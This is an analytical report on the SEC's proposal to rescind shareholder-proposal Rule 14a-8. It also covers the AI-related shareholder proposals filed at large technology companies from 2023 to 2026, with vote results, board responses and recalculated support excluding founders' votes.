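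The SEC originally defended the rule as a form of disclosure. In the late 1930s it reasoned that managers misled other shareholders if they asked for proxies without mentioning a proposal they knew a shareholder would raise at the meeting. That argument could support some version of the rule even on the narrow reading. In 1947 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule. A&O Shearman expects a lawsuit if the SEC goes ahead, and points out that if the rule is unlawful now, it has presumably been unlawful for much of its history.

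The SEC also argues that the rule no longer works as its drafters intended. They expected few proposals, low costs and frequent support from management, but companies now spend money and use managers' time on proposals that rarely win a majority. The SEC adds that the rule has held back the development of state law.

The cost of a proposal to each shareholder depends on the size of the company. If a proposal cost $500,000 to handle, an investor with $10,000 of stock would bear half a cent at a developer worth $1 trillion and $10 at a company worth $500 million. Large companies receive most of the proposals, so the cost to each shareholder is usually tiny, though shareholders who oppose the proposal bear it too.

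The argument from low support is even weaker at companies like Alphabet and Meta, where no proposal can win a majority if the founders oppose it. Proposals have also changed many companies before. After a wave of proposals, the share of S&P 500 companies that let large long-term shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's proxy card rose from less than 1% in 2014 to 85% by 2024.

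The two sides also disagree about withdrawals. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC reads the high withdrawal rate as a sign that shareholders file mainly to start a negotiation, which it says they could do on social media. Supporters of the rule can reply that shareholders should want a negotiated change. A company can ignore a post, but under the rule it must print the proposal if it doesn't settle.

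### The cost of reaching other shareholders

Without the rule, the engineer might still be able to raise her proposal at the meeting under the company's bylaws, but the company would not have to print it. She would have to write her own proxy statement, file it with the SEC, send it to other shareholders and ask them to return her card instead of the company's. The SEC argues that electronic delivery has made this practical. It has made it cheaper, and at a widely held company she could reach much of the vote by contacting a few hundred institutions. But she would still need lawyers, and probably a firm to collect the votes. Few people would pay for that to win an advisory vote when their own shares might rise by a few dollars at most.

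A linked change to Rule 14a-4 would make it harder for a shareholder to win a campaign using her own proxy materials. Shareholders who return the company's proxy card can also let its managers vote their shares on matters the card doesn't list. Managers currently lose that authority over a proposal if its proponent tells the company in time that she will send her own materials to holders of enough shares to pass it, and then proves that she did. Companies have therefore felt compelled to list such proposals on their own cards. *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (National Law Review, 2026) describes an amendment that would let managers keep the authority if the proxy statement described the proposal and how they meant to vote, and if the card had a box shareholders could tick to withhold their votes.

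Suppose holders of 70 votes return the company's card without ticking the box, and holders of 20 return the engineer's card in favour. Under today's rules, managers could not cast those 70 votes on her proposal if she had met the conditions. Under the amendment, they could cast them against it, even if most of those shareholders had never read about it. The SEC can fairly say that anyone who objects only has to tick the box, but many people don't read the cards they sign.

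Small shareholders have also lost a cheaper way to campaign. An investor with more than $5 million of a company's stock who urges others to vote a certain way, without collecting their proxies, must file any written material with the SEC as a "notice of exempt solicitation". The notice appears online beside the company's filings. Smaller holders used to file these notices voluntarily because institutions and proxy advisers were likely to see them. The SEC's staff ended that practice in 2026. Small holders can still publish their letters on a website, but far fewer voters will see them there.

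Investors objected before the SEC had published its plan. As You Sow (2026), which represents shareholders, condemned it on 1 September, and the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* (2026) called the rule a "cornerstone" whose removal would destabilise corporate governance. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, the fund manager Trillium and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) were among the first to file comments, in the week after the SEC published the plan (SEC online comment file). In late November the SEC had not issued a final rule, and A&O Shearman thought one was unlikely to affect the 2027 season.

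### What could replace it

If Rule 14a-8 is repealed, shareholders' right to make proposals will depend on the state where a company is incorporated and on what the company chooses to allow. Delaware's statute permits "proper business" at annual meetings without defining it, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes advisory proposals. Shareholders of Delaware companies can amend the bylaws without the board's consent, so they could add a right to make proposals. But they would first have to get that amendment to a vote without Rule 14a-8.

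Microsoft has promised to keep accepting shareholder proposals through 2027. The company holds its annual meeting in December, later than most, so the promise could matter if the SEC abolishes the rule in 2027. The promise doesn't cover later years or other developers.

Britain screens shareholder proposals but still lets small shareholders file them. Under the Companies Act 2006, a public company must put a resolution to its annual meeting if the request comes from holders of 5% of the votes, or from 100 shareholders with an average of at least £100 each in paid-up capital. Paid-up capital usually means the shares' nominal value, often a few pence per share, rather than their market price. If the nominal value is 10p, the 100 shareholders need an average of 1,000 shares each, which would cost £5,000 at a market price of £5. That is more than a token holding, but far less than the $50 billion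 that 5% of a trillion-dollar company would cost. The shareholders can attach a statement of up to 1,000 words, and the company pays to circulate the resolution if the request arrives before the end of its financial year. A British resolution can also bind the board, usually if it wins 75% of the vote. If an American state let 100 small shareholders file a proposal together, AI campaigners could still get proposals to a vote. Most of them could not meet the Texas threshold of $1 million or 3% of the shares, which SpaceX uses.

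## What have shareholders asked technology companies to do about AI?

The current run of AI proposals at large technology companies began at Microsoft in December 2023, when shareholders voted on a request for a yearly report about misinformation. Investors have since filed proposals on training data, surveillance, electricity, jobs and the duties of board committees. Most ask only for a report, and such proposals are harder for companies to exclude under Rule 14a-8.

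In February 2024, a proposal asking Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5% of the vote. It came from the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions. Most later proposals received less support. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The subjects changed and the number of proposals rose to at least ten, so the addition of weaker proposals may explain part of the decline.

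The table gives the main results. They include the founders' votes, which hold down the figures at Alphabet and Meta.

| Meeting | Company | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Microsoft | Yearly report on AI misinformation | Over 21% |
| February 2024 | Apple | Report on its use of AI | 37.5% |
| Spring 2025 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 20.1% |
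| Spring 2025 | Meta | Yearly report on training data | 9.9% |
| June 2025 | Alphabet | Yearly report on training data | 12.3% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries | Over 27% |
| December 2025 | Microsoft | Report on human rights checks | 26.3% |
| Spring 2026 | Amazon | Report on data centres and climate targets | 18.4% |
| Spring 2026 | Meta | Yearly report on training data | 10.2% |
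| June 2026 | Alphabet | Yearly report on training data | 12.2% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | Outside assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% |
| June 2026 | Alphabet | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% |
| December 2026 | Microsoft | Report on human rights checks | Vote due on 8 December |

Alphabet's 2026 figures come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and count abstentions, as the company does. Excluding abstentions raises the figures by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

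Alphabet's board opposed all ten shareholder proposals on its 2026 ballot. In its proxy statement, Alphabet (2026) said it often finds that it has already addressed the issue a proposal raises. It is also less inclined to support requests that are narrow, that micromanage the company, or that shareholders keep resubmitting after they win little support. This last criterion is partly circular because Alphabet's founders hold most of the votes, so the board can cite their opposition as a reason to oppose a proposal again. Alphabet added that some proponents seem to want publicity and keep their proposals on the ballot even when private talks are going well. Outsiders can't check this because neither side publishes the talks.

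### Misinformation

The 2023 Microsoft proposal came from a campaign run by the investment firm Arjuna Capital and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholder action on technology. They and their partners filed similar proposals at Alphabet and Meta for spring 2024, in a year when more than half the world's population lived in countries holding elections. The filers asked each company to report yearly on the false information its generative AI produces or spreads, what it is doing about the problem, and how well those measures work.

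The request won more than 21% of the vote at Microsoft, a result that a trade publication called impressive for a first attempt. ISS then recommended voting for it at Meta and Alphabet. It failed at both companies, although Open MIC reports that most of Meta's independent shareholders supported it. In July 2024 the filers submitted the request to Microsoft again. Microsoft had by then published its first transparency report on responsible AI, which the filers took as encouragement to ask for more.

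In 2026 Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, brought the subject back to Alphabet. It asked the board to hire an outsider to assess "additional actions the company could take to mitigate the proliferation of false information", rather than asking the company to write a yearly report. The board would publish a summary and could choose whether the assessment covered extra human reviewers, better software or protection for whistleblowers.

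Vancity supported its case with tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information. NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini model repeated false claims nearly 17% of the time, and that the image generator Nano Banana Pro produced images supporting false claims every time a tester asked. The image test didn't measure how often ordinary users come across false images. Vancity also listed lawsuits over AI falsehoods in three American jurisdictions and Brazil. In another case, Google removed its Gemma model from one of its platforms after a senator complained that it had invented criminal allegations about her.

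The board replied that Google already does a great deal. In 2025 an internal team ran more than 350 exercises to try to provoke bad outputs. The company also marks AI-generated images, audio and video with an invisible watermark, publishes technical summaries of its models and works with outside evaluators. These measures may well reduce the problem, but the board gave no figure for how often the models still get things wrong. Listing more policies only partly addresses Vancity's case, because Vancity had acknowledged that Google had policies against false outputs and questioned whether they worked.

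The proposal won 9.3% of the vote. Three European fund managers, Comgest, Kutxabank Gestión and Anima, had declared their support in advance, according to *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, an entry in a voting database run by the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network. Anima reasoned that an independent assessment would let shareholders judge whether the existing measures were effective.

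### Training data

The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, has asked several developers where they get their AI training data. Its proposal at Alphabet calls for a report on the risks that "unethical or improper usage of external data" poses to the company and to "public welfare". Alphabet would also have to explain how it reduces those risks and measures its success, and update the report every year.

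The group argues that AI developers are running short of good training data on the open internet and may be tempted to use personal information, copyrighted works, or business secrets that customers type into their products. As evidence that Alphabet might do this, the group cited an Irish inquiry into one of the company's AI models and the settlement of a lawsuit over tracking people who browsed in private mode. It also complained about Google's long-standing ties with American intelligence agencies.

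Alphabet's board answered that the company keeps an auditable record of the data behind each of its AI models and applications. Since 2023 the company has also let website owners opt out of having their pages used for some of its AI training. Both are relevant to the request, and the record would be especially useful to an outside auditor, but shareholders can't see it. The board did not respond to the point about intelligence agencies.

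Support for the proposal barely changed between 2025 and 2026, slipping from 12.3% to 12.2% at Alphabet and rising from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta. Microsoft shareholders rejected a similar proposal in December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). Glass Lewis estimates that, after adjusting for founders' extra votes, the proposal had more support from outside shareholders than any other AI proposal at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta in 2026.

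Other conservative proposals did far worse. At the same Alphabet meeting, a proposal from the National Center for Public Policy Research for a report on the lack of "viewpoint diversity" among the company's leaders won 0.16% of the vote. A proposal about politicised content moderation, filed on behalf of the Heritage Foundation, won 0.21%. The training-data proposal resembled one that a left-wing privacy campaigner might file, and many investors seem to have judged it by its text rather than its sponsor.

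Even so, Alphabet and Meta could leave the proposal off their 2027 ballots, because shareholders at each company have voted on the subject twice and support fell short of the 15% needed after a second vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists the proposal among those that can come back, but this seems to be a mistake about when the 15% minimum applies.

### Human rights, surveillance and war

Cloud companies rent out computing power, storage and AI tools to customers that include armies and police forces. Zevin Asset Management (2026) filed a proposal at Alphabet for two of its clients and urged shareholders to support it. The proposal called for a report on how gaps in the company's oversight could lead its products to "facilitate surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting in contexts of governmental overreach". Zevin's main example was Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract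 with the Israeli government. Zevin argued that the contract's terms limit Google's ability to restrict how the government uses the service, and so appear to conflict with Google's own acceptable use policy.

Alphabet's board cited the company's privacy controls and the figures it has published since 2010 on government requests for users' data. Those figures cover governments that ask Google for information about other people, but under the Nimbus contract, which the board didn't mention, the government is the customer. The proposal received 6.0% of the vote. In 2025, a related proposal for a report on how Alphabet checks for human rights risks in conflict areas had received about 4.5%.

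Support was much higher at Microsoft, which has no controlling founder. On 1 July 2025, 59 shareholders with more than $80 million of stock filed a proposal about the company's human rights due diligence, the process by which a company looks for harm it might contribute to and tries to prevent it. They explained their case in a letter, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, they asked Microsoft to report on how effective the process is at "preventing, identifying, and addressing customer misuse" of its AI and cloud products. The request covered misuse that violates human rights or international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war.

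Events that summer helped the filers. Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology and found no evidence of misuse. Journalists then reported that the military was storing data from the mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. A second review confirmed it, and in September 2025 the company cut off some of the services involved. This is the best argument for the proposal, because a review process that missed something reporters could find from outside may be missing other things too.

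Microsoft's board recommended voting against the proposal. In November it added material to its proxy statement describing a new portal for raising concerns about its technology and stronger due diligence steps, according to Boardroom Alpha, which tracks company filings. Of the two main proxy advisers, ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it.

The proposal was also opposed outside the company. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called it an attempt to single out Israel, and its partner JLens, a network of Jewish investors, filed a notice urging shareholders to reject it. The request names no country, but Israeli military use prompted it, so the objection is more about the filers' purpose than their wording. An investor could reasonably distrust the campaign and still want to know whether the checks work.

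The proposal won 26.3% of the vote. In a companion request at the same meeting, an individual shareholder asked Microsoft to report on its data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, including the risk that governments would use them for surveillance or repression. GeekWire reports that this request received more than 27%.

The filers' own shares accounted for almost none of these totals. If Microsoft were worth $3 trillion, $80 million in stock would be less than 0.003% of its shares. Nearly all of the 26.3% came from investors who had not signed the proposal and who decided based on its argument, a proxy adviser's recommendation or their own voting policy.

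In 2026 a Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed the due diligence proposal again with 55 other shareholders. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) puts their combined holdings at more than $300 million. Slightly fewer shareholders filed than the year before, but their average holding rose from about $1.4 million to $5.4 million, so some larger investors had probably joined.

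The filers had also added to their case. They cited reports that the Israeli military held at least 635 active subscriptions to Microsoft services, and that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had tripled its reliance on the company's cloud in the second half of 2025. They also said that Microsoft had provided cloud services to Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs. They were dissatisfied with Microsoft's June 2026 summary of the second review. In it, Microsoft did not explain the investigators' methods or say whether the Israeli military had used the surveillance data to choose targets in Gaza, and it set no deadlines for the improvements it promised.

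In 2025 Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests over the war. The filers also argue that this may discourage employees from reporting misuse, which would further weaken due diligence. Microsoft might answer that it can discipline protesters and still welcome internal reports. An assessment of the process could show whether employees believe that.

Much of the evidence concerns data storage rather than AI models, so the proposal is only partly about AI. But a company that can't tell what a customer stores on its servers will also struggle to tell what that customer does with a model running on them.

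The filers also made a financial argument. The text published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice centre, warns of legal and operational risks and lists problems Microsoft has already faced, including employee opposition, a boycott and damage to its reputation. A fund manager who must vote in clients' financial interests can support the proposal on those grounds without taking a position on Gaza.

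*Microsoft Aktie* (AktienCheck, 2026) lists four shareholder proposals for Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. They cover climate disclosure, human rights due diligence, data operations in conflict regions, and splitting the roles of chairman and chief executive. The board opposes all four, and the due diligence proposal would need almost twice its 2025 support to pass. The results were still pending in early December.

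### Energy and climate commitments

AI data centres use so much electricity that they threaten the climate targets their owners set before the AI boom. At Amazon, 18.4% of votes in 2026 supported a proposal for the company to report on how data centres and AI will affect its ability to meet its existing greenhouse gas targets. That was the highest support for any AI proposal at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta that year, though down from 20.1% in 2025. A similar proposal at Meta won 6.9%.

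The Alphabet version came from a fund run by Trillium, an investment firm that specialises in social and environmental issues. It asked how the company would meet its climate commitments "given the massively growing energy demand from artificial intelligence and data centers". Alphabet aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030, but by 2024 they had risen by 51%. If both figures cover the same emissions, Alphabet would have to cut them by two thirds in six years, from 151% of their 2019 level to 50%, while it rapidly builds data centres.

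Trillium suggested that the report include contingency plans, a stress test and a year-by-year path to the 2030 goal. Alphabet's board replied that a second report would be duplicative because the company's annual environmental report already discloses its progress and difficulties, such as the slow arrival of carbon-free power. The existing report could show investors how far behind the company is, but Trillium mainly wanted to know how it would catch up. The proposal won 7.3% of the vote, compared with 8.2% for a similar one in 2025.

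Inspire Investing, a conservative Christian fund manager, filed a proposal about the same data centres from the opposite political position. It asked Alphabet to report on how its water use fits with its duty to maximise shareholder value and with its AI plans. It wanted the report to focus on cost and efficiency and leave out "non-fiduciary metrics". Inspire noted that 72% of the fresh water Alphabet withdrew in 2024 came from sources at low risk of depletion or scarcity, leaving 28% that did not. The board gave much the same answer as it gave Trillium, and the proposal won 1.5% of the vote. Inspire's criticism of activists may have put off the investors most likely to care about water, while those who shared its politics may have seen no need for a report.

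Neither Trillium nor Inspire asked Alphabet to build fewer data centres. Inspire wanted to be sure that a water shortage wouldn't delay AI development, so a company that fully satisfied Inspire might develop AI faster.

Campaigners have objected both to how Microsoft's customers use AI and to the power it uses. As You Sow complained that Microsoft was marketing AI to ExxonMobil and Chevron as a way to find and extract more oil while promising to cut its own emissions, according to Minerva Analytics, which researches shareholder votes. In December 2025 shareholders rejected a proposal for a report on the subject. The AI boom has also led to a proposal at the Southern Company, an American electric utility, whose shareholders voted in 2026 on a request for a report about the cost of data centres.

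### Jobs

Workers' organisations took an early interest in AI proposals. Besides the AFL-CIO's success at Apple, shareholders voted on several proposals in 2024 at media companies including Netflix, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Glass Lewis links these proposals to the 2023 strikes, in which actors and writers demanded limits on AI. By 2026 few proposals at large companies were about jobs, though Walmart's shareholders voted on one about the effects of AI and automation on its workforce.

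An Amazon shareholder proposed an advisory council on AI that would focus on workers. Glass Lewis reports that the proposal received 0.001% support. Even the least popular proposal on Alphabet's ballot received about 160 times that share. Glass Lewis doesn't explain the figure, but the Amazon proposal may have been raised from the floor of the meeting, after nearly everyone had voted. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what investors think about AI and employment.

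SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, filed a proposal asking Alphabet to report on how American immigration policy affects the company's operations. In September 2025 the government had raised the fee for an H-1B visa, which skilled foreign workers use, from $215 to $100,000. SOC pointed out that six of the eight people who wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the Google paper behind today's language models, were born outside the United States.

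SOC was worried that a shortage of staff might make Alphabet lose its lead in AI, not that AI would replace staff. The board said that hiring was a matter for managers, and that a public report would show competitors how the company recruits. The proposal won 1.8% of the vote.

### Oversight by the board

In October 2025 Alphabet removed civil and human rights from the written duties of its audit committee. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian nonprofit, responded with a proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. SHARE asked the board to give the committee "formal oversight on the responsible development and deployment" of AI, including risks to the human rights of users and others. Under the proposal, the committee would discuss important matters with the full board and review how well the company carried out its own AI policies.

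SHARE (2026) announced the proposal with Parnassus Investments, an American fund manager, and the Danish pension fund PFA. They argued that Alphabet had fallen behind companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Cisco, which had each given a board committee responsibility for AI. They also cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations without consent.

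Alphabet's board answered that AI is too important to leave to one committee, so all the directors oversee it. It added that a new Risk and Compliance Committee, set up in the same month as the changes SHARE objected to, deals with AI risks "as needed". That committee met once in 2025, but it had existed for less than three months by the end of the year.

If the whole board is responsible for AI, no director in particular has to study the subject before a meeting or notice when managers stop reporting on it. A committee with written duties has a reason to do both, but an audit committee already has to supervise the accounts, and Alphabet's met 13 times in 2025. Glass Lewis thinks worries about overloading such committees may have contributed to the proposal winning only 3.7% of the vote. It also reads the vote as a sign that investors won't overrule a board on how to organise itself unless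 someone has identified a clear problem.

Adopting the proposal in full would not have required Alphabet to change or delay any product. The committee could have asked better questions, but its charter would have given it no new power to stop a release.

SHARE and the same pension plan also asked Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online shops, to commit to respecting human rights and following international standards in its use of AI. The board called the idea a "solution in search of a problem" and accused SHARE of sending companies a standard policy regardless of what they do. BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports that 86% of votes went against the proposal.

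Investors sometimes made more progress through private talks than through votes. The Quebec investor group MÉDAC asked 14 Canadian companies to sign a government code of conduct on AI. Shareholders rejected the proposal at nine, but MÉDAC withdrew it at others, including Power Corporation of Canada, after discussing it with the company.

### Who files, and what they want

Six of the ten proposals at Alphabet in 2026 came from religious investors, funds with links to unions, and fund managers who choose investments partly on ethical grounds. Conservative groups filed the other four. These filers usually own a small share of the company, and many have been filing proposals on other subjects for years.

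Most of the religious filers approach AI as a human rights issue. Sister Maria Timoney, who speaks for the lead filer of the Microsoft proposal, describes herself as a faith-based investor who wants to keep the company's technology away from abuses. Some members of the Jewish Investor Network also signed the proposal, citing Jewish values, while JLens had opposed the 2025 version on behalf of other Jewish investors.

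Conservative groups worry more about political bias and censorship. One proposal at Microsoft in 2025 asked how the company oversees the risk that its generative AI discriminates against religious or political views. PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* records 0.69% support for the proposal. At Alphabet that year, a request for a report on discrimination by generative AI won less than 0.5% support.

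The two sides do agree on keeping the right to file proposals. Microsoft promised to accept them through 2027 in an agreement with Paul Chesser, a director at the National Legal and Policy Center. The nuns who file at Microsoft will benefit from the agreement as much as he does. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026) reports that Chesser's group has asked Procter & Gamble and Oracle for the same commitment.

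Nearly all filers base their case on harm to the company, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers, even when they are plainly worried mainly about other people. That limits what they can ask for, because their case is weaker when the company would not have to pay for the harm.

### Proposals on catastrophic risk

None of the ten proposals on Alphabet's 2026 ballot addressed catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI systems, dangerous capabilities or the pace of development. The same is true of the six proposals Microsoft's shareholders voted on in 2025 and the four due for a vote in December 2026. Glass Lewis's review of the 2026 season at Amazon and Meta doesn't mention any proposals on these topics, although it describes only some of the proposals at those companies.

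SHARE's proposal came closest to covering loss of control. In its supporting statement, SHARE warned that AI "may create new unforeseen risks to the human rights of billions" of people. An audit committee with the duties SHARE wanted could have counted loss of control among those risks and asked managers about it. But the committee could also have met all of the proposal's requirements by considering only privacy and discrimination.

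Some of the language in other proposals sounds more alarming than the risks it describes. Vancity quoted a reviewer who, writing about fake videos, feared disinformation "on a catastrophic scale". It also quoted a senator who, after a Google model made up accusations, told the company to shut the model down "until you can control it". The "existential threat" Vancity mentioned was to the generative AI industry, from its own falsehoods. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* is about early proposals on misinformation and doesn't discuss human extinction.

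The National Legal and Policy Center argued that Alphabet could lose its position in the "AI arms race", and with it its high valuation, if it handled data carelessly. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe use the same phrase, but their concern is that competition will make developers careless.

Alphabet's board addressed the subject more directly than most of the filers did. In its reply to Vancity, the board said Gemini 3 had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, though no shareholder had asked what those evaluations found. It also said its outside evaluators included Apollo Research, which is best known for testing whether AI models deceive the people who run them.

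The gap has several possible explanations. The usual filers have experience in human rights, climate and privacy, and may have applied it to AI rather than start on an unfamiliar subject. People who worried early about catastrophe, such as Tallinn, put their money and effort into private laboratories and research. Filers may also have expected companies to exclude such proposals, though a request for a report on safety testing would have been less likely to be excluded.

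The timing of annual meetings may also explain part of it. Alphabet's shareholders voted in June 2026, three months before Amodei called for a slowdown in his essay. If Alphabet keeps the same calendar, proposals for its 2027 meeting will be due around 25 December 2026, so an investor persuaded by the essay could still file one if she has held enough shares for long enough.

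## Why do AI proposals lose, and how much support do they have?

Alphabet's founders control 52.7% of the company's votes. Many other shareholders don't vote, so if the founders used all their votes in June 2026, they cast about 60% of the total on each shareholder proposal. The official percentages are therefore a poor measure of what the other owners want. Estimates that exclude the founders' votes are a better one, provided they count the right shares.

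### Alphabet without its Class B shares

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class C shares carry none, and investors can buy both on the stock market. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and directors and executives hold 92.2% of them.

Shareholders cast 12,370.4 million votes on the training-data proposal, counting abstentions, and 1,511 million were in favour, or 12.2%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* takes these totals from the results that Alphabet filed with the SEC on 11 June. To estimate what ordinary shareholders thought, the article subtracts all 8,357.8 million Class B votes, on the assumption that every one of them went against the proposal:

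1,511 ÷ (12,370.4 − 8,357.8) = 1,511 ÷ 4,012.6 = 37.7%

The article calls this assumption conservative, but it gives the highest Class A support that the totals allow. If the holders of 500 million Class B votes didn't vote, Class A holders must have cast 500 million more of the votes against, and their support falls to 33.5%. If all Class B holders voted, but cast 100 million of their votes for the proposal, Class A support is 35.2%.

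An estimate of the non-insider vote covers everyone except founders and executives, so it should include the roughly 650 million Class B votes held by people who are neither directors nor executives. Removing only the directors' and executives' votes leaves about 4,670 million, which puts support for the training-data proposal at about 32%.

The table applies both methods to seven of the ten shareholder proposals on the ballot.

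| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official result | Without Class B votes | Without directors' and executives' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% | 82% |
| Report on training data | 12.2% | 37.7% | 32% |
| Assessment of AI misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | 25% |
| Report on climate goals and data centres | 7.3% | 22.6% | 19% |
| Report on data privacy and surveillance | 6.0% | 18.5% | 16% |
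| AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% | 11.5% | 10% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.5% | 4.6% | 4% |

The founders' votes decided the result only for the proposal to give every share one vote. That proposal won 31.1%, close to the 32.4% it would have won if every Class A vote had supported it and every Class B vote had opposed it. The filers of the same request in 2025 estimated that 98% of unaffiliated Class A votes supported it, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

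None of the AI proposals would have passed under either method. The audit-committee proposal would still have lost by almost eight to one. Alphabet's Class A holders were willing to oppose the board on other subjects at the same meeting. Assuming all Class B votes followed the board's recommendations, only 41% of Class A votes supported executive pay, and 54% supported the re-election of John Hennessy, the board's chair.

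AI proposals also lose at Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, where no founder can block them. Even the 37.5% support at Apple in 2024 was well short of a majority. Outside support for the training-data proposal at Alphabet was therefore high for an AI proposal, though it looked small in the official result.

Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of the votes at Meta in 2026. If he voted against the training-data proposal, the 10.2% support it received came entirely from the remaining 39.2%, so at least 26% of other shareholders' votes were in favor. The figure is higher if some of those shareholders didn't vote.

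By the same arithmetic, Open MIC's claim that most of Meta's independent shareholders supported the 2024 proposal on misinformation is probably right, though only by a small margin. ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go "Beyond Platitudes"* puts support for the proposal at 17% and Zuckerberg's voting power at 61%, so at least 44% of the other votes were in favour. That share passes 50% if shareholders cast less than about 92% of all possible votes, which is likely, since the figure for proposals at Alphabet in 2026 was 87%.

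### Palantir's 56%

Palantir sells data analysis and AI software to governments and companies. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic congregation, asked it to publish an assessment of how its products affect human rights, particularly when immigration authorities and the police use them. The board opposed the request, saying that an assessment would give investors no materially useful information and citing its duty of confidentiality to customers.

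PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies* records 12.47% support for the proposal at the meeting on 3 June 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace Urge Palantir to Conduct Human Rights* (2026) says that 56% of non-insider votes were in favour. Stockman (2026) repeated the 56% figure in a July news report, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice published it again in October while campaigning for the human rights proposal at Microsoft.

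The figure can't be right. Palantir's three founders own a special class of shares, Class F. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) explains that Class F receives however many votes the founders need to bring their total to 49.999999% of the votes present, so everyone else casts the other half. If the founders all voted against the proposal, its 12.47% came from that half, which makes support among other shareholders about 25%. Excluding the few votes held by other directors and executives raises it to roughly 26%.

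The 12.47% of all votes can equal 56% of the non-insider vote only if non-insiders cast 22% of the total. Any proposal with official support above 22% would then have more than 100% support from non-insiders.

The mistake seems to come from the share ownership table in Palantir's proxy statement, which the filers used to work out how many votes insiders had. Under SEC rules, the table includes shares that a person could acquire within 60 days through options or stock awards. Palantir's directors and executives had rights to about 59.5 million such Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. The filers therefore appear to have subtracted nearly 600 million votes that nobody could have cast.

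The corrected 26% is about the same as support for the human rights proposal at Microsoft in 2025. According to the filers, the Palantir proposal's supporters included some very large investors, among them the Californian pension fund CalPERS, New York City's five pension plans and Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The filers also say that BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode together own more than 22% of Palantir, which would give them at least 23% of the votes not held by the founders. A week after the meeting, the filers had no conclusive evidence of how those four had voted.

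### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis, but these figures include the founders' votes. Amazon is the only one of the three without a controlling founder, so a proposal backed by a fifth of outside votes would get 20% there but only 6.5% at Alphabet. The average can therefore fall just because a larger share of the proposals are at Alphabet. Amazon also kept seven proposals off its 2026 ballot, and if any were about AI, that year's average includes fewer Amazon results than it otherwise would have.

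The subjects of AI proposals also changed between 2025 and 2026. Three proposals went to a vote in much the same form in both years: the data-centre request at Amazon and the training-data requests at Meta and Alphabet. Average support for these three fell only from 14.1% to 13.6%, while the average for all AI proposals fell more than four times as much.

Several new proposals with little support pulled down the 2026 average, mainly one at Amazon for a worker-focused AI council and two at Alphabet, on water and the audit committee. If Glass Lewis's average covers ten proposals including these three, leaving them out raises it to about 10%, slightly above the 2025 average. The change in the mix of proposals can therefore explain the entire fall from 2025.

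The larger fall between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain because fewer results can be compared directly. Misinformation proposals did well in 2024, an election year, while a 2025 request about discrimination by generative AI won almost no support at Alphabet. Investors also became less willing to support social and environmental proposals of any kind. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that average support for these proposals fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025. Support for AI proposals was unusually high in 2024, especially at companies where founders cast most of the votes, so much of the later fall may be a return to the usual level.

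Support for governance proposals, such as requests for equal voting rights, stayed around 30% over the same period, so shareholders were evidently still willing to oppose boards on some issues.

Prescriptive wording may have reduced support for some proposals. The audit-committee result fits Glass Lewis's explanation that investors let boards organise their own oversight unless there is a clear problem. But a proposal to require one vote per share won about 20 times as much support as one requesting a report on water, even though it was far more prescriptive. Investors seem to accept a prescriptive proposal when they already agree with its aim. Wording also can't explain the small declines in support for proposals whose text hardly changed.

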